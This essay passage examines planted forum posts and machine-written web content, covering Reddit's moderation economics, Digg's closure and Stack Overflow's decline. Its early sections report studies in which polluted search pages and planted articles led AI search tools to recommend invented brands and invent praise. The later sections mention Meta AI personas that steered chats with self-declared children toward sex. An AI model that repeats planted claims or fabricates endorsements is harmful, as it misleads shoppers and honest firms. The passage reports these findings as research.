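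In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) tested 12 newer models. For each of 225 products, they saved ten search results and replaced the leading real brand on some of the pages with an invented one. When they altered the top three pages, the most resistant model recommended the invented brand for 13.3% of the products and the least resistant for 73.8%. Larger models were not reliably safer. In a smaller test on digital products, altering only the first page led the two most vulnerable models to recommend the invented brand 27% of the time. When the same page was in any lower position, they did so 1% to 4% of the time.

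The top position is therefore worth far more than the others, much like the winner-takes-all prize in Hu's model. Anyone with an account can often compete for it, since user-written pages held 52% of the first places in Luo and Chen's searches, compared with 23% of all places.

A planted comment usually can't replace one brand with another across a page. It is closer to another version of the test, in which Luo and Chen inserted a promotional paragraph and left the real brands in place. That was the weakest of their three methods on average, apparently because the remaining brand names led the models back to real products.

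The type of product also mattered. With three altered pages, the models recommended a fake for 82% of dining products, 60% of supplements, 31% of electronic accessories and 23% of phones and computers. They tended to recommend fakes less often where their answers without search already favored the same brands. It would probably be harder for an unknown headphone maker to displace Sony in a chatbot's answer than for a peptide seller to get mentioned.

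Asking the models to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands raised the share of fake recommendations by 10.5 percentage points on average. The models also added praise that the altered pages did not contain. One described an invented brand of screen protector as "frequently recommended" in technical communities. A firm that plants one post may therefore make its product look widely recommended without planting more.

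### A test on the live web

Both experiments skip the step of getting a post published and ranked. Liu and colleagues tested that step in April 2026 by publishing 27 articles on nine sites, including YouTube, Medium and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. The articles covered an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on an existing debate. The team asked ten AI search tools about each topic every day for a week.

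Eight of the ten tools cited the posts about the invented concept, but only three cited the posts about the product, and three cited those about the opinion. After a tool first cited the product posts, 36% of its later answers cited them on average, but only 5% repeated any of their distinctive claims.

In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues tried ten more invented topics, including products, places and foods. Nine were picked up, each by three to eight of the tools. Across all ten, 32% of answers cited the posts and 29% repeated something distinctive from them. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) concluded that the tools mostly didn't pick up topics other than the concept, which fits the first three topics but not the follow-up.

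Nobody else had written about the successful topics. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who exploited the same weakness by writing a false article about tech reporters' skill at eating hot dogs. Within a day, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating it, though Anthropic's Claude was not. The opinion posts had to compete with an existing debate, and after the first citation only 3.5% of answers repeated anything distinctive from them. A headphone maker similarly has to compete with thousands of genuine reviews, so firms that sell obscure or very new products have the most to gain.

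Publishing more articles brought more citations, but with diminishing returns. A topic with one article on the Chinese site Sohu received 24 citations, and another topic with 20 articles received 128. The comparison is rough because each number of articles was tested on a different topic. But if an extra post costs about a dollar, even a much smaller return may justify it.

Moderators may also act too late. Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing the ones about the invented concept four days later, when the test ended.

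Reddit was not one of the nine sites, so the best evidence of planted posts there reaching live AI answers is OtterlyAI's account of its own campaign. In *Buying Reddit To Win AI Citations Is The New Link Farm*, Manic (2026) argues that planting Reddit posts for chatbots works today but will soon stop working, just as Google eventually penalised sites that bought links.

### Who recommends the knives?

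This evidence shows that firms can buy planted posts and that such posts can influence AI answers, but not how much of an ordinary forum is fake. Vijeh, who runs a website for knife collectors, looked for signs of paid promotion in 51,129 comments from six knife forums on Reddit.

Vijeh scored the 987 people who had written at least ten comments by how often they named a brand, giving extra weight to those who kept naming the same one. The top 5%, or 49 accounts, wrote 11.3% of the brand mentions in threads where someone asked what to buy. When Vijeh shuffled the commenters' names among the mentions 1,000 times to see what chance would produce, the average share was 7.9%. The difference is about 50 of the 1,471 mentions, or about one per account. For one brand, the gap was much wider, at 31% against 8%, but with many brands to compare, one may stand out partly by luck.

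The accounts looked normal. Like those in a comparison group, they were 4.5 years old and had posted in 66 forums. They could belong to enthusiasts who love one brand of knife, or somebody could have prepared them well, since the sellers advertise accounts with long and varied histories. Vijeh concluded that public data can show concentration but not its cause. The method would also miss a campaign that used each account only a few times, because it excluded accounts with fewer than ten comments.

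Other attempts to identify planted posts have the same difficulty. GreenFlux Blog's *Agentic Astroturfing Hits Reddit, UI Bakery Campaign Discovered* found that several accounts praising one software product were a few months old and had first gathered votes with cat pictures and memes. The blogger inferred a campaign but didn't accuse the software company of running it. My Wife Quit Her Job's *How Sellers Game Reddit to Control What AI Recommends* traced a chatbot's advice on electric toothbrushes to an account that posted only product recommendations. Both suspicions are plausible, but neither writer had evidence of payment. Clumsy accounts like these are the easiest to find, so they may not be typical of planted accounts.

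The size of the industry is no better as a measure. Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* cites an estimate that the Chinese market for generative engine optimization reached 34.9 billion yuan (about $5.1 billion) in 2025, but that figure includes firms that only improve their clients' own websites. Of the 13 providers that Liu and colleagues surveyed, most offered to write content or monitor AI answers, and only a minority advertised placing posts across several sites.

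Researchers could identify Amazon products whose sellers cheated from the groups where those sellers recruited reviewers, but outsiders have no comparable list of planted comments on Reddit. They can't see payments, shared logins or most of what moderators have deleted, so they can't tell how many planted comments they have missed or how many enthusiasts they have wrongly suspected.

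## Have user-input sites become worse because of it?

Outsiders can't count the planted comments on a forum, but they can look for the damage those comments should cause. If planted posts were ruining a headphone forum, its readers would trust recommendations less each year, its regulars would drift away, and the site might eventually close. All of these also happen for other reasons. Regulars leave when a redesign annoys them, and young sites close because nobody comes. The case against planted posts would be strong if the damage followed a measured rise in planting and was worse in threads about what to buy than in threads where nobody has anything to sell.

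No large forum seems to have a public record of that kind. The estimate that nearly one in five of Amazon's five-star reviews came from suspicious networks covers only 2023, so it can't show a trend. Researchers have more often counted machine-written text, which is easier to find.

### Machine-written text isn't always planted

Suppose a forum has 1,000 comments. Honest members wrote 900 of them unaided and 60 with a chatbot's help, perhaps because English is their second language. Firms planted the other 40, writing 30 with AI and 10 by hand. A perfect AI detector would flag 90 comments, 60 of them from honest members, and miss the 10 that firms wrote by hand. If honest members write 120 of the next year's 1,000 comments with a chatbot, the flagged share rises from 9% to 15% even if the number of planted comments stays the same.

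Real detectors also make mistakes, especially on short texts. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) used a free detector called Binoculars, which on one set of texts missed 4% of machine-written passages of 256 tokens but 20% of those with 128 tokens (roughly 100 words). If 5% of websites were mostly machine-written and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about one in six flagged sites would be false alarms.

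The researchers avoided this problem by classifying whole websites. They took 15 pages from each site, removed the text that recurred on every page, and trained a classifier on the spread of the detector's scores. On sites of known authorship, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.12% of the human-written ones and missed about 2% of the machine-written ones. A forum could pool each account's comments in the same way, but an account that posts only two comments would not supply enough text.

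They then applied the method to 117,069 English-language sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and dated each site by its earliest sampled page. Of the sites that were new in late 2022, 2.0% were mostly machine-written, compared with 25.0% for the first half of 2025 and 20.9% for early 2026. Across the whole sample, which goes back to 2020, the share was 7.3%.

The recent dip may only mean that the detector misses text from newer models. In September 2026, He, Govindan and colleagues built 67 sites with the latest AI tool from Wix, a web-hosting company, and their method detected none of them. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, so the published shares are lower bounds. Pangram, a commercial detector, detected the Wix text but would have cost over $100,000 for 100,000 sites, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

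About 80% of the mostly machine-written sites were clearly run to make money, for example through advertising or selling a service, compared with 60% of the others. The machine-written sites were less likely to offer subscriptions or ask for donations (3.1% against 8.6%), which suggests that they make their money from people who visit only once. One owner had 18 such sites with over 290,000 posts between them, and each site credited all its articles to a single invented author. Another group of 32 sites carried no advertising but linked to sites that pay to raise their search rankings. Like the seller with a disposable name, these owners lose little when a reader feels cheated.

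None of this measures forums. He, Govindan and colleagues cite research that found machine-written text growing sharply on Medium, a blogging site, and on Quora, a question-and-answer site, but only slowly on Reddit. That is mildly reassuring about Reddit, although those counts may also have missed text from newer models, and they don't show who paid for a comment. Machine-written text elsewhere could still affect forums indirectly. He, Govindan and colleagues searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions in 2025, and 44% of the searches returned at least one mostly machine-written site in the top ten results. People who find such pages have more reason to add "reddit" to their searches, which makes a planted comment on Reddit more valuable.

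A large volume of AI-generated material doesn't necessarily reach many people. The music streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks draw only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the uploads are all new while the streams include decades of older music. Deezer also labels the tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. A forum can't do the same if it can't tell which comments are planted, and a planted comment about headphones can reach people without being recommended, because they have already opened the thread it appears in.

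### The site that blamed bots

Digg is a rare case of a user-input site whose management blamed bots for its closure. Kevin Rose founded it in 2004 as a place where readers submitted links and voted on them. According to Set Side B's *DiggDead* (2026), an account by a blogger who used the site, cliques of influential users manipulated the old Digg by voting for one another's posts. A badly handled redesign in 2010 then drove many people to Reddit, and by 2012 Digg had lost 90% of its traffic. So Digg had suffered both vote manipulation and an exodus of users long before language models could have contributed to either.

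In March 2025, Rose and the Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian bought Digg back. TechBriefly's *Rose and Ohanian relaunch Digg as AI-powered Reddit rival* (2026) reported that they started with a private trial for 67,000 invited users in 21 communities. They opened a public beta in January 2026. They expected bots, and Rose proposed combining many weak signs that a user was genuine, since no single one would be a "silver bullet". For example, a community for owners of Oura smart rings might ask members to prove they owned one. Phones might also detect that several members had attended the same meetup. Proof of ownership would be a good defence against people who praise headphones they haven't worn, but it wouldn't stop a firm from giving a pair to a paid reviewer.

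Spammers arrived within hours of Digg's public launch. *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), a letter to users from Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, says the spammers had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from the site. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but could no longer trust the votes and comments on its pages. On 13 March, about two months after the launch, it took the site offline and laid off much of its staff. 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* concluded that the plan to combine signs of trust hadn't worked. It is unclear how much of that plan was running by then, since the ring test and the meetup test were only possibilities in January.

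The letter also admits to a second problem, people's loyalty to the communities they already had, and describes the pull of established platforms as "a wall". On X the same day, the company gave only this kind of explanation, saying, without mentioning bots, that Digg hadn't found the right "product-market fit". PC Gamer's *Digg, which just relaunched in January, lays off staff and shuts down* (2026) reproduced the post.

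A company that has failed to attract users has an obvious reason to blame bots. Digg's letter doesn't give the number of real users or the share of votes that came from bots, so outsiders can't check whether bots or a lack of users was the bigger problem. The Set Side B blogger, who had commented often on Digg, remembered bots pushing content but complained as much about Digg's own use of AI for moderation and summaries. In the discussion under *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026) on the older technology news site Slashdot, one reader who had paid $5 for early access had heard nothing from Digg about the closure, and another had never been interested in the new version. These are a few people's impressions, but they don't suggest that bots overran a thriving community.

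The two problems probably made each other worse. Suppose bots cast 1,000 votes a day. On a site where people cast 100,000, the bots cast about 1% of the votes and rarely decide which posts rise. If people cast only 500, the bots cast two-thirds and more or less choose the front page. Visitors then have little reason to come back, so people cast even fewer votes the next day. Digg's closure is therefore fairly good evidence that bots can stop a new forum from getting started, but much weaker evidence that they can shut down an established one.

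The Digg case is also an imperfect example of planted posts destroying trust in recommendations, because spammers who wanted Google to count their links could profit even if no human ever read them. They exploited a reputation that Digg had earned years earlier, took up its moderators' time, and made its votes less reliable.

Digg came back in May 2026 as an aggregator of news about AI. It found stories by tracking the activity of 1,000 researchers, investors and commentators on X, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. The terms it published in June excluded user submissions, which kept spammers from submitting links. Reader voting returned in September. Digg still relied on posts on X, another user-input site, and Engadget noted that founder Kevin Rose hadn't explained how the new version would keep bots out.

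### The questions that went to chatbots

Stack Overflow has lost far more contributors than Digg ever regained, though probably not because of planted posts. Programmers who once posted questions there and waited for a volunteer to answer can now ask a chatbot. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Good Question!* that contributions had been falling for years before ChatGPT and then fell faster. They also fell relative to contributions on Russian and Chinese sites, whose users couldn't easily get ChatGPT, which suggests that the chatbot caused much of the acceleration.

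Each programmer who switches may be choosing sensibly, yet programmers as a group can end up worse off. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) models this and takes its name from the finding that a new road can make everyone's journey longer. In the model, people choose in each round between a chatbot and a forum. The chatbot is excellent just after its developer trains it, then becomes outdated until the developer retrains it. The forum gets better as more people use it, because more people are there to answer questions.

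In their example, a freshly trained chatbot is worth 3 to each user, and its value halves every round. If p is the share of people who use the chatbot, the forum is worth 1 − p. Everyone starts on the chatbot. After that, people choose according to what each option was worth in the previous round:

p(next round) = e^C / (e^C + e^F)

C is the chatbot's value and F is the forum's. Under the formula, more people choose the better option, but never all of them. The table shows what happens if the developer never retrains the chatbot.

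| Round | Share using the chatbot | Chatbot's value | Forum's value | Average benefit per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 95% | 1.50 | 0.05 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 34% | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

If the chatbot didn't exist, everyone would use the forum and get 1 in every round. With the chatbot, users are ahead at first and have a total of 6.2 instead of 6 after six rounds, but by round 20 they have 12.2 instead of 20. The forum is nearly empty while the chatbot is still good, so people who give up on the chatbot find few others there to answer them.

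Some of this loss arises because the formula keeps a third of the users on a chatbot that has become worthless, whereas real programmers would presumably notice and leave. The developer would also lose money by never retraining. In the same example, the most profitable plan is to retrain in seven of the 20 rounds, which gives users about 29.6, far more than the forum alone would. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that in other cases the most profitable plan can leave users worse off. Once the forum has emptied, the developer can keep most of its users without giving them very good answers, so it may retrain too rarely.

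Developers now release new versions of their chatbots every few months and let them search the web, so chatbots go out of date more slowly than the model assumes. But the model also overstates how well retraining works. It assumes that retraining always restores a chatbot to full quality, even if everyone has left the forum and there are no new posts to learn from.

The experiment by Wachs and colleagues shows how losing some contributors could discourage others. Between June and October 2022, they gave randomly chosen Stack Overflow questions one or two anonymous upvotes. Within four weeks, 18.4% of the askers had answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3% of those whose questions got no extra vote. Much of this effect seems to have arisen because a vote moved the question up the rankings, which made an answer more likely, and people who had received help were more inclined to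 give it. A site with fewer visitors has fewer people to vote and answer, so the remaining members probably contribute less too. The experiment ended before ChatGPT appeared and tested only extra encouragement, not the loss of it.

Wachs and colleagues also cite a comparison with Reddit, whose programming forums have stronger social ties and saw no drop comparable to Stack Overflow's after ChatGPT's release. Planted posts are a poor explanation for the difference, because marketers have at least as much reason to plant them on Reddit. A better explanation is that people went to Stack Overflow mainly for answers, which a chatbot could supply, and to Reddit partly for company. But the comparison dates from 2024, and chatbots have become much better since.

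A headphone forum could suffer in both ways. People who only want to know how to pair their headphones with a phone will ask a chatbot, and those who would have answered them lose a reason to visit. That leaves fewer genuine owners in the threads where firms plant recommendations. A fall in posting wouldn't show which of these had happened, but a survey of people who had left might.

### How the sceptics' arguments have held up

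Some writers expected generative AI to do little harm of this kind. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, AI as Normal Technology's summary of a 2023 essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that AI makes disinformation cheaper to produce without giving anyone new capabilities. They reason that propagandists already had enough text but struggled to get people to see it, and that AI hasn't changed this. They therefore consider watermarks and AI detectors a waste of effort.

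Deezer's figures fit this argument well, as do the prices agencies charge for planted Reddit comments, which are far above the cost of producing the text. OtterlyAI, which built its own Reddit communities to reach chatbots, had to supply the engagement as well as the posts.

But lower costs can do a lot of damage on their own. The 50 headphone makers in the earlier example all began planting posts when the cost fell, although none had gained a new capability. Forums also make distribution easier than Kapoor and Narayanan's argument implies, since anyone can reply in a popular thread, and bots can vote as well as write. Since 2023, chatbots have also spread claims they find in posts.

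Search engines don't seem to be much of a barrier to machine-written sites either. In the Bing results that He, Govindan and colleagues studied, mostly machine-written sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for the rest. The comparison covers only sites that reached the top 20, so it can't show how many others didn't.

The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar point about supply on Astral Codex Ten, also in 2023. A prolific human writer already produces more arguments against vaccines than most people will ever read, so a million automated copies would hardly change what anyone sees. This point applies less well to product reviews, where repetition is itself persuasive. Thirty people who say their headphones lasted four years are much more convincing than one, provided they seem to be different people.

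Alexander also expected communities to protect themselves, because the best ones resemble villages, where members know one another at least slightly and have standards an ordinary chatbot couldn't meet. The Zurich experiment counts against this idea, since members of r/changemyview gave the bots many awards and didn't spot them. Smaller communities may do better. The Set Side B blogger had noticed no serious bot problem on MetaFilter, a long-running discussion site, though r/changemyview's members hadn't noticed the Zurich bots either.

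Scott Alexander predicted on Astral Codex Ten that if social defences failed, companies would adopt drastic measures against bots, and users would accept them because the alternative was to log off. Digg had a strong incentive to adopt such measures but closed anyway. However, it seems to have relied on bans and detection rather than the proof of humanity or payment Alexander had in mind, so its closure is only weak evidence against his prediction.

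Alexander's other safeguard was brands' fear of being caught. He reasoned that someone who discovered that their online friend of a year was a Pepsi bot would never buy Pepsi again, so brands would avoid the tactic. That fear may explain why the known campaigns use passing recommendations and staged threads rather than long friendships. It does little to deter these shorter tactics, because moderators can rarely prove who is behind an account.

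Alexander predicted that the bots would mostly promote crypto scams, or make people feel slightly better about some company with a good PR agency, because people rarely change their minds about politics. This looks right so far, since it fits the peptide sellers and comment vendors of 2026, although nobody has compared their numbers with those of political campaigns. Some of his other predictions can't be settled until 2030. For example, he gave a 95% chance that fewer than 10% of his readers would by then have had a good friend for more than a month who they learned or strongly suspected was a chatbot.

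Alexander did expect one harm, that people would become warier of strangers. He had once nearly blocked a woman who turned out to be a genuine reader of his blog, and he thought better chatbots would lead him to block more people like her. Whole sites are becoming warier in a similar way. Kingsbury's small server struggled to tell real applicants from machine-written ones, r/Biohackers stopped its members from starting threads on two subjects, and arXiv, an archive of research papers, now limits how many each person may submit. In the Slashdot discussion of Digg's closure, one reader recalled thinking that Slashdot's refusal to accept new members was "incredibly stupid" and would slowly kill the site, but had lately begun to think there might be no other choice.

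## Why does the platform's owner not stop it?

Nobody owned Hardin's pasture, so nobody could turn the herdsmen away. Reddit, Amazon and TripAdvisor belong to companies that can ban anyone who abuses their sites and that lose money if readers leave. If planted posts were ruining a headphone forum, its owner should want more than anyone to stop them. On this view, the site is like a private field rather than a commons, and its owner will look after it.

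The objection works if the owner bears most of the damage. In the earlier example, a planted post earned its firm $5 and cost the 50 headphone makers $20 in future profit. A company that owned all 50 would not allow the post, but Reddit doesn't own any of them. It loses money only when planted posts make people visit less often or advertisers pay less. Someone who buys bad headphones because of a planted comment may never connect the two. Reddit can therefore have good commercial reasons to allow a post that harms readers and honest firms far more than it harms Reddit.

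### What Reddit earns from trust

*Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Reddit took in $895 million from July to September 2026, 53% more than a year earlier. Advertising brought in $847 million of that. AI developers' payments for the site's conversations depend directly on the conversations being genuine, but those payments can't have exceeded the remaining $48 million, about 5% of revenue.

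Advertising also depends on trust, though less directly. Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, told Fortune (2026) that "the most radical thing a platform can offer is people talking to people". PPC Land (2026) reported in June that, in a survey Reddit commissioned, 84% of its monthly American users said that research on the site made them more confident about what to buy. Advertisers would presumably pay less to reach these shoppers if the shoppers stopped believing what they read there. Until then, an advertisement beside a staged thread about headphones earns as much as one beside a real thread.

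Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) argues that Reddit earns from all its posts, "real or fake". Each page view does earn money either way, but fake posts could still reduce Reddit's total revenue if they drive readers away. An owner may not know whether fakes help or hurt its site, since even Gandhi and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about Amazon in two versions of their study.

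Investors react to a smaller audience much faster than readers lose trust. On 29 October 2026, Reddit beat its own revenue forecast but warned that fewer people were arriving from search engines. It said that if this continued, its 130 million daily users could fall by a "low-double-digit percentage" in the fourth quarter. Its shares dropped 17% in after-hours trading, according to BFM Bourse's *Reddit plonge de 17 % sur fond d'érosion de son audience*. Although the warning wasn't about bots, removing any undetected bots that Reddit counts as daily users would lower a figure that investors watch closely. Some shareholders would welcome their removal anyway, including one who wrote on a forum for Reddit investors that the site's whole value lay in human opinions.

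### Removing a real person by mistake

Reddit's revenue for the quarter works out at about $6.87 per daily user, or roughly $27 a year. Suppose that banning a real member by mistake costs Reddit $27, and that leaving a planted account alone costs it $3 in lost trust. If q is the probability that a suspicious account is planted, a ban pays when

3q > 27(1 − q)

so q must be above 90%. Reddit would leave alone an account that was 80% likely to be planted. Now suppose the account also costs readers and honest headphone makers $24, which brings the total damage to $27. If the mistaken ban still costs $27, then banning the account is worthwhile for everyone together once q passes 50%, but Reddit would still wait for 90%. The $3 and the $24 are invented, and the real figures would be hard to measure even for Reddit. The mistaken ban may well cost more than $27, because people who log in and use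 the app bring in over 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience.

Users also worry about such mistakes. After Reddit announced new measures against bots in March 2026, PPC Land (2026) described the reaction of one user who had lost her Instagram account after being falsely accused of automation, and who could not recover it by sending videos of herself. Reddit also planned to give more weight to users' reports of suspected bots. A headphone maker could abuse this by reporting its critics as bots.

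Reddit is similarly cautious about AI-written text. In the March announcement, Reddit (2026) said that people who use AI to write can seem "off", but that it would not restrict the practice across the site for now. Each forum may set a stricter rule. The lack of a site-wide restriction protects honest members who need help with English, but it also helps marketers who post AI-written praise from ordinary accounts.

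Reddit has also let members hide their posting histories. Moderators complained that bot farms were using the feature to conceal coordinated posting, since a history full of product recommendations is one of the few clues volunteer moderators can check. Reddit's detection software still has access to hidden histories. One moderator suggested requiring accounts to be a year old before they could hide anything, which would make bot farming more expensive.

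These decisions all involve a tradeoff between serving real users and detecting fake ones, so they are poor evidence that Reddit tolerates abuse for profit. LevelFields, an investment research firm that advertised on the site, made a more direct accusation. It sued Reddit in 2024, alleging that the company did too little to stop automated clicks, which advertisers had to pay for. A judge dismissed the case that December because Reddit's contract promised "reasonable means" of delivering advertisements but did not promise to exclude fraudulent clicks from the bill. The ruling was based on the contract, so it doesn't show how many clicks were fake or what Reddit knew about them. But a platform that can charge advertisers for fraudulent clicks has less reason to prevent them. PPC Land notes that Reddit does filter out invalid clicks and uses outside firms to check the results.

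### What removals measure

Reddit's enforcement is certainly large. The table shows the figures it has published.

| What Reddit counted | Amount | Date or period |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts removed | 100,000 a day on average | March 2026 |
| Fake votes cancelled | Nearly 2 million a day | June 2026 |
| Views of spam prevented | Up to 23 million a day | June 2026 |
| Spam posts and comments caught by automated systems | About 25,000 a day | January–March 2026 |
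| Posts and comments removed by moderators | Over 81 million, or about 440,000 a day | July–December 2025 |

PPC Land corrected its article to say that Reddit had long been removing accounts at about the reported rate, so the figure of 100,000 accounts did not reflect a new crackdown.

Reddit announced its campaign against stealth marketing on 6 July 2026. It said that it now looked for suspicious signals as soon as someone opened an account, and used large language models to find coordinated posting and artificial hype that its older systems had missed. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) reported that users had seen 20% less spam in the first quarter than a year earlier. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) gave the same figure but compared it with the previous three months, which would mean that spam was falling much faster.

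A count of removals can't show how many planted posts are left. Suppose firms plant 1,000 headphone comments a day and Reddit removes half of them, leaving 500. A year later, firms plant 3,000 a day and better software removes 60% of them. Reddit now removes 1,800 a day instead of 500, yet 1,200 remain. If firms instead cut back to 200 a day, removals fall even though far fewer planted comments remain.

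The July figures caused this confusion. Social Media Today took the 23 million spam views as a sign that fake activity had increased significantly, but Reddit attributed the growth in the spam it caught mainly to better detection. The 20% fall in exposure comes closer to measuring the spam that remains, but Reddit can only count views of posts that it eventually recognises as spam, so a planted headphone recommendation that nobody ever suspects counts as an ordinary comment.

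In 2018, Reddit banned 944 accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation. According to Novaknown, 282 of these accounts had earned some karma, and Reddit's routine moderation had removed 145 of those (51%) before its investigation began. The true detection rate was probably lower, because this figure leaves out accounts that nobody found. The figure also predates AI that could write convincing comments, and Reddit's detection has changed since then.

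Prices provide a rough check that doesn't depend on Reddit's counts. On 2 November 2026, four months after the campaign began, Novaknown found sellers offering upvotes for 2 cents each, comments from aged accounts for 20 cents, and an account registered in 2022 for 56 cents. If Reddit cancelled nine in ten bought votes, each surviving vote would cost 20 cents, and 20 of them would cost $4. A headphone maker that expects to earn $5 from a comment could still barely afford them. But sellers may not deliver what they advertise, and the cheapest votes may disappear almost at once. Another seller's price of $9.99 for one comment might reflect a better chance of survival.

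A post can also make money before Reddit removes it. Shanzila Ahmed, whose startup ReachLLM tries to get brands into chatbot answers, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of its Reddit posts within a day. Reddit has since removed some of those posts, and Ahmed responds by publishing new ones. Suppose Reddit deletes a headphone comment after it has earned 50 cents of the $5 it could have earned. The text and the account cost about 22 cents, so the firm still makes a profit. For a firm like this, the speed of removal matters as much as the number of posts removed.

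### The volunteers' share

Moderators did more than 52% of the removals on Reddit in the second half of 2025, according to The Star. That probably understates their part. Reddit's total of 154 million for that period includes posts and comments that their own writers deleted, as well as those that moderators or staff removed. Moderators removed 81 million, about 52.5% of the total, so their share must be higher when users' own deletions are excluded.

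Automated tools handled 68.6% of the moderators' removals, and people made the other 25 million or so by hand, about 138,000 a day. Most of these probably had nothing to do with firms, since moderators also remove posts that are off-topic or badly formatted. Paying staff $15 an hour to make these removals, at 30 seconds each, would have cost about $3.2 million for the six months. If they also read nine acceptable posts for each one they removed, the cost would have been about $32 million. Reddit (2026) reported net income of $252 million for the last quarter of 2025 alone, so it could afford this. It would be harder to hire people who know enough about headphones or peptides to spot a suspicious recommendation.

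The volunteers' unpaid work also weakens the owner objection. Reddit doesn't pay moderators for the time they spend on planted threads, so it has less reason to prevent them. In response to complaints from r/Biohackers' moderators, a Reddit spokesperson said the company uses human review and automated systems and gives moderators tools to identify likely spam accounts, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search*.

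Moderators have some of the advantages that Ostrom found in lasting commons. Reddit's *Default open* describes a layered system, under which a headphone forum can ban links to shops or require reviewers to say how they got their headphones. The people who write the rules know the subject.

Reddit's boundaries are much weaker. Novaknown found new Reddit accounts on sale for about 9 cents, so almost anyone can return after a ban. Cheap accounts also undermine penalties that start low and rise for repeat offenders, because a firm can use a new account for each offence. Moderators can see what people post, but only Reddit can see shared logins and other technical signs that link accounts.

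Ostrom also stressed that the monitors should be users themselves or answerable to them. On Reddit, whoever starts a forum becomes its moderator, and members generally have no vote. Ahmed told Bloomberg that some clients in niche industries had got into AI answers by creating and moderating their own forums. In such forums, the firm that benefits from planted posts decides which posts to remove. Reddit can intervene. It removed OtterlyAI's four communities, and in the second half of 2025 it acted on 878 reports under its code of conduct for moderators, though it didn't say how many involved brands.

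Even honest moderators have a weaker incentive than the fishers who policed their own waters, because the fishers kept the fish. A moderator gets a better forum and perhaps its members' gratitude, while Reddit gets the advertising revenue.

### When the platform supplies the content itself

An owner may also fill its site with its own AI-generated content. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan expected this of sites such as TikTok, where an algorithm chooses what people see. It hardly matters who made a video on such a site, and if AI-generated videos hold people's attention, the platform is likely to recommend more of them. By then, some AI-generated videos had tens of millions of views, and TikTok was experimenting with AI avatars.

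Meta has gone further by building AI characters into its social networks. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* reports that Meta's AI assistant had reached over 700 million users, and that the company's AI tools had increased the time people spent on Facebook by 8% and on Instagram by 6%. These figures don't show how much of the extra time went to generated material, since AI also helps choose which posts and advertisements people see.

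The article also cites a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that Meta's AI personas steered conversations towards sex, even with users who had said they were children. This is more serious than failing to catch somebody else's bots, because Meta supplied the personas. It shows that an owner's control over its site doesn't guarantee that what appears there is safe for users, though it doesn't show that Meta wanted those conversations or profited from them.

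A persona that people know is artificial damages trust less than a planted post, because nobody mistakes it for an independent customer, but it still competes for attention. Reddit has chosen to label the automated accounts it permits and tells readers to assume that everyone else is human. The labels should help readers recognise honest bots, but a planted account that Reddit fails to catch could be more convincing because readers will assume it is human. Reddit's checks on suspicious accounts are meant to reduce that risk.

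### Would more competition help?

*AI, Antitrust & Privacy* argues that competition between platforms can make things worse when they earn their money by holding attention and targeting advertisements, even though readers who dislike one platform can in principle move to another. The article cites an estimate by the UK competition authority that firms which give up targeted advertising while their rivals keep it earn around 70% less. A company that would prefer to restrain itself may not be able to afford it.

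The same can happen with attention. Suppose two platforms each earn $100. If one adopts a more compulsive AI feed, it takes $20 from the other, but people tire of social media in general, which costs each platform $15.

| Choice | First platform earns | Second platform earns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither adopts the feed | $100 | $100 |
| Only the first adopts it | $105 | $65 |
| Both adopt it | $70 | $70 |

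Each platform earns $5 more by adopting the feed, whatever the other does, but if both adopt it, both end up $30 worse off. A company that owned both platforms would not adopt the feed, because moving $20 from one to the other would gain it nothing. Each platform has its own owner, but people's attention is a commons that the owners share.

The numbers are invented, and the article is mainly about privacy, so neither shows that competition has increased the number of planted posts. Competition could even reduce them if readers favored sites with fewer of them. But someone shopping for headphones can tell which site has more advertisements much more easily than which has more planted recommendations, so a company that spends heavily on removing planted recommendations may win few readers from a rival that doesn't.

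## Can paywalls and posting fees stop it?

A platform that can't reliably tell planted posts from honest ones could charge for both. At a cent per post, someone who writes one comment a month would hardly notice the charge, while a spammer who writes a million would owe $10,000. A headphone maker that plants a few hundred recommendations would owe a few dollars, and its response will depend on how the site charges.

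| Measure | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Charge to read | The size of the audience, and whether the owner depends on readers or advertisers |
| Charge to join | The price of replacing a banned account |
| Charge per post | The price of every post, honest or planted |
| Refundable deposit | The price of posts that somebody judges unwanted |
| Quota | The number of accounts a firm needs |

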